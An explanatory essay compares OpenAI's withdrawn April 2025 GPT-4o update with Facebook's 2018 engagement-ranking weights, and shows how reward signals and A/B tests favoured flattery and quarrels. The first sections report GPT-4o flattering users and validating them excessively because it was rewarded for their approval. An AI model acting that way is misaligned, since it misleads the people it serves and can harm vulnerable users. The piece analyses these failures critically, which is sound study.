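In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Facebook changed its News Feed in January 2018 to encourage conversation between friends, but the weights it used also encouraged quarrels, and it spent years cutting them. Both changes had looked good in the companies' live tests.

### A flattering update

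OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. After training a model to imitate good replies, OpenAI adjusts it with reinforcement learning, using reward signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users.

The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, changes to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It does not say what the primary signal was or how the signals were weighted. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases,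 though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model designer who mentioned another possible cause, a faulty system message (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation).

Changes that are harmless separately can make a model favour flattery when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.4. Any two changes leave the honest reply ahead by 0.2, but all three put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2. If the starting model finds the two replies equally likely and the KL penalty has a β of 0.05, adding the third change shifts the best policy from favouring the honest reply by 55 to 1 to favouring the flattering one by 55 to 1.

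OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The ratings were also part of the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. The results of the company's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its own rules required models to avoid it.

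*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. As in the sycophancy experiments, people's willingness to come back did not indicate a problem.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", and says it released the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it.

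The release finished on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the system message. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it restored the version from late March, which chief executive Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

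The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. An update that was live for a few days can't explain all of these, and a count of cases doesn't show how many would have happened with a less flattering chatbot.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to take hands-on testing more seriously. It also promised an optional trial phase for some updates and clearer release notes. It did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

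In a July 2025 Georgetown Law brief, four former technology officials at US agencies complained that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. They also asked which safety measures the update had passed, and by what threshold. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

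OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model, the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* repeated the company's finding that the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. It also repeated early measurements in live use, which showed falls of 69% for free users and 75% for subscribers. If the same kind of grader supplied both the reward and the test scores, some of the improvement may reflect sycophancy that the grader fails to detect.

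User feedback remained part of training. OpenAI trains GPT-5's router, which picks the model that answers each request, partly on when users switch models and which replies they prefer. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. Engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Unlike thumbs, these choices are elicited judgements, so GPT-4o's history is evidence against rewards based on elicited judgements as well as those based on behaviour.

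Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company pays attention to whether users return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI took account of people who missed GPT-4o's warmth in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a tone such as "friendly". Choosing a tone in advance is more deliberate than approving a pleasant reply, but the company can't learn from that choice whether a friendly chatbot still disagrees when it should.

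Improved testing could help. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in real, de-identified conversations and labelled the results automatically. The system card describes this as a check for disallowed content, but the same method could measure sycophancy without depending on whether users liked the reply.

### Thirty points for a comment

In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and sharing less. In January 2018, the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said people would probably spend less time on Facebook but the time would be more valuable. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cited internal documents showing that the company also wanted to reverse the decline in engagement. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had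 disclosed many such documents to US authorities.

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points that Facebook assigned for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Comment, message or reshare of some length | 30 |

Facebook multiplied the point total by 0.5 if the people involved had only a group in common and by 0.3 if they were strangers, then ranked posts to encourage as many points as possible. Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for event replies.

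The discount for strangers did little to limit arguments. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or fighting about race. If every comment came from a stranger and was long enough to earn 30 points before the discount, the comments earned 16,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 144,000 points, the same as 144,000 likes at full weight. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", though his business also depended on Facebook's traffic.

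Facebook had some evidence for its weights. In just over a month, its researchers surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. From experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, they also predicted how much more the authors would post. This evidence covered how much people value the comments they exchange and whether comments keep them posting, but not whether other people benefit from seeing the posts that attract comments. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the document mentioned no survey questions about the content itself. Facebook replied that it had done a "significant amount" of research and run three tests before the launch.

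The change worked by the usual measures. Comments fell more slowly, and daily use mostly rose in tests in August 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But time spent looking at the News Feed rose, according to an internal note that Metz describes. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant ones.

But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Internal researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. An analysis in November 2018 found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers and sites. A 2019 report found that the change had promoted articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, according to Nieman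 Lab (2021). One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new ranking had led it to shift its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This was the party's own estimate, and it may have been convenient for the party to blame the algorithm.

Staff proposed removing a boost for posts that people were likely to pass along long chains of reshares. Facebook made this change for civic and health content in spring 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but a staff member's memo recorded that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", was the metric that the proposal was meant to correct.

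### The angry reaction

Facebook's reaction emojis were "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced how their weights changed:

| | Love | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the article's emphasis on anger because Facebook had given all the new emojis the same weight. This correction to the headline is fair, but weighting them equally was itself a judgement about value. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" to show they disliked something, but pressing it made Facebook show similar posts more often.

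In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, low-quality news and "toxic" posts. Staff proposed giving emojis different weights that year, but the company rejected the idea at the last minute. Penalties for bad posts didn't reliably compensate, because scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even when their scores were halved. When staff were choosing between a weight of 0 and 0.5 for the angry reaction in July 2020, they asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

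Merrill and Oremus report that after the weight fell to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Facebook could apparently have made this change earlier without losing engagement. But Merrill and Oremus don't say how large the improvement was, and in the same round of changes Facebook also raised the weight of "love" and stopped counting one-character comments.

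Angry reactions also made up a small share of the points. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have contributed less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. They could still matter for the posts that attracted most of them, but the 30 points for a comment probably did more to reward arguments.

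Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that the ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", some of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that a team at the company worked to limit this.

### Good results and missed warnings

OpenAI's weights set how much a user's approval counted relative to the company's other aims, and Facebook's set how much an argument counted relative to a like. Before launch, neither company had checked the consequence that mattered: for OpenAI, whether the model had become more sycophantic, and for Facebook, whether posts with many comments were good for the people who saw them.

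An A/B test would probably have missed part of Facebook's problem. Publishers and political parties write for the entire network, so they have little reason to change their posts until the new ranking launches to everyone. ChatGPT's flattery, by contrast, was already in the replies it wrote during the test, so OpenAI could have measured it then.

People at both companies had evidence of problems that the main metrics did not show. OpenAI's testers were uneasy before the release, and Facebook had users' survey answers within months. Facebook reacted faster when the metric reduced use of the app. In April 2018 it found that MSI was lowering the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it would balance MSI with more video, according to Metz. Facebook did not stop rewarding anger until two years after that.

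The flattery ended sooner partly because it was obvious. ChatGPT users could see it in their own conversations and post examples, while Facebook users had no second feed to compare with their own. Experts cited by Georgetown Law warn that subtler sycophancy would be harder to detect.

These accounts make the mechanism plausible and document the warnings, but they can't show how often such failures happen, because no one investigates a feedback signal that works well. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year and withdrew one, but withdrawals don't give the failure rate, since Altman thought the March version was too sycophantic as well.

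OpenAI's published account does not isolate the signal responsible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams identified "the culprit" as too much weight on exchanges that users liked, a firmer conclusion than the company has published. OpenAI could test this by training a model with each combination of the suspected changes (eight models for three changes) and measuring sycophancy in each. Meta ran a similar, smaller test by training its assistant with three different weights on hearts.

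Even a clear change over time on Facebook is hard to interpret. One security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months that included the new ranking's first year. But those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence, which had given people other reasons to be angry.
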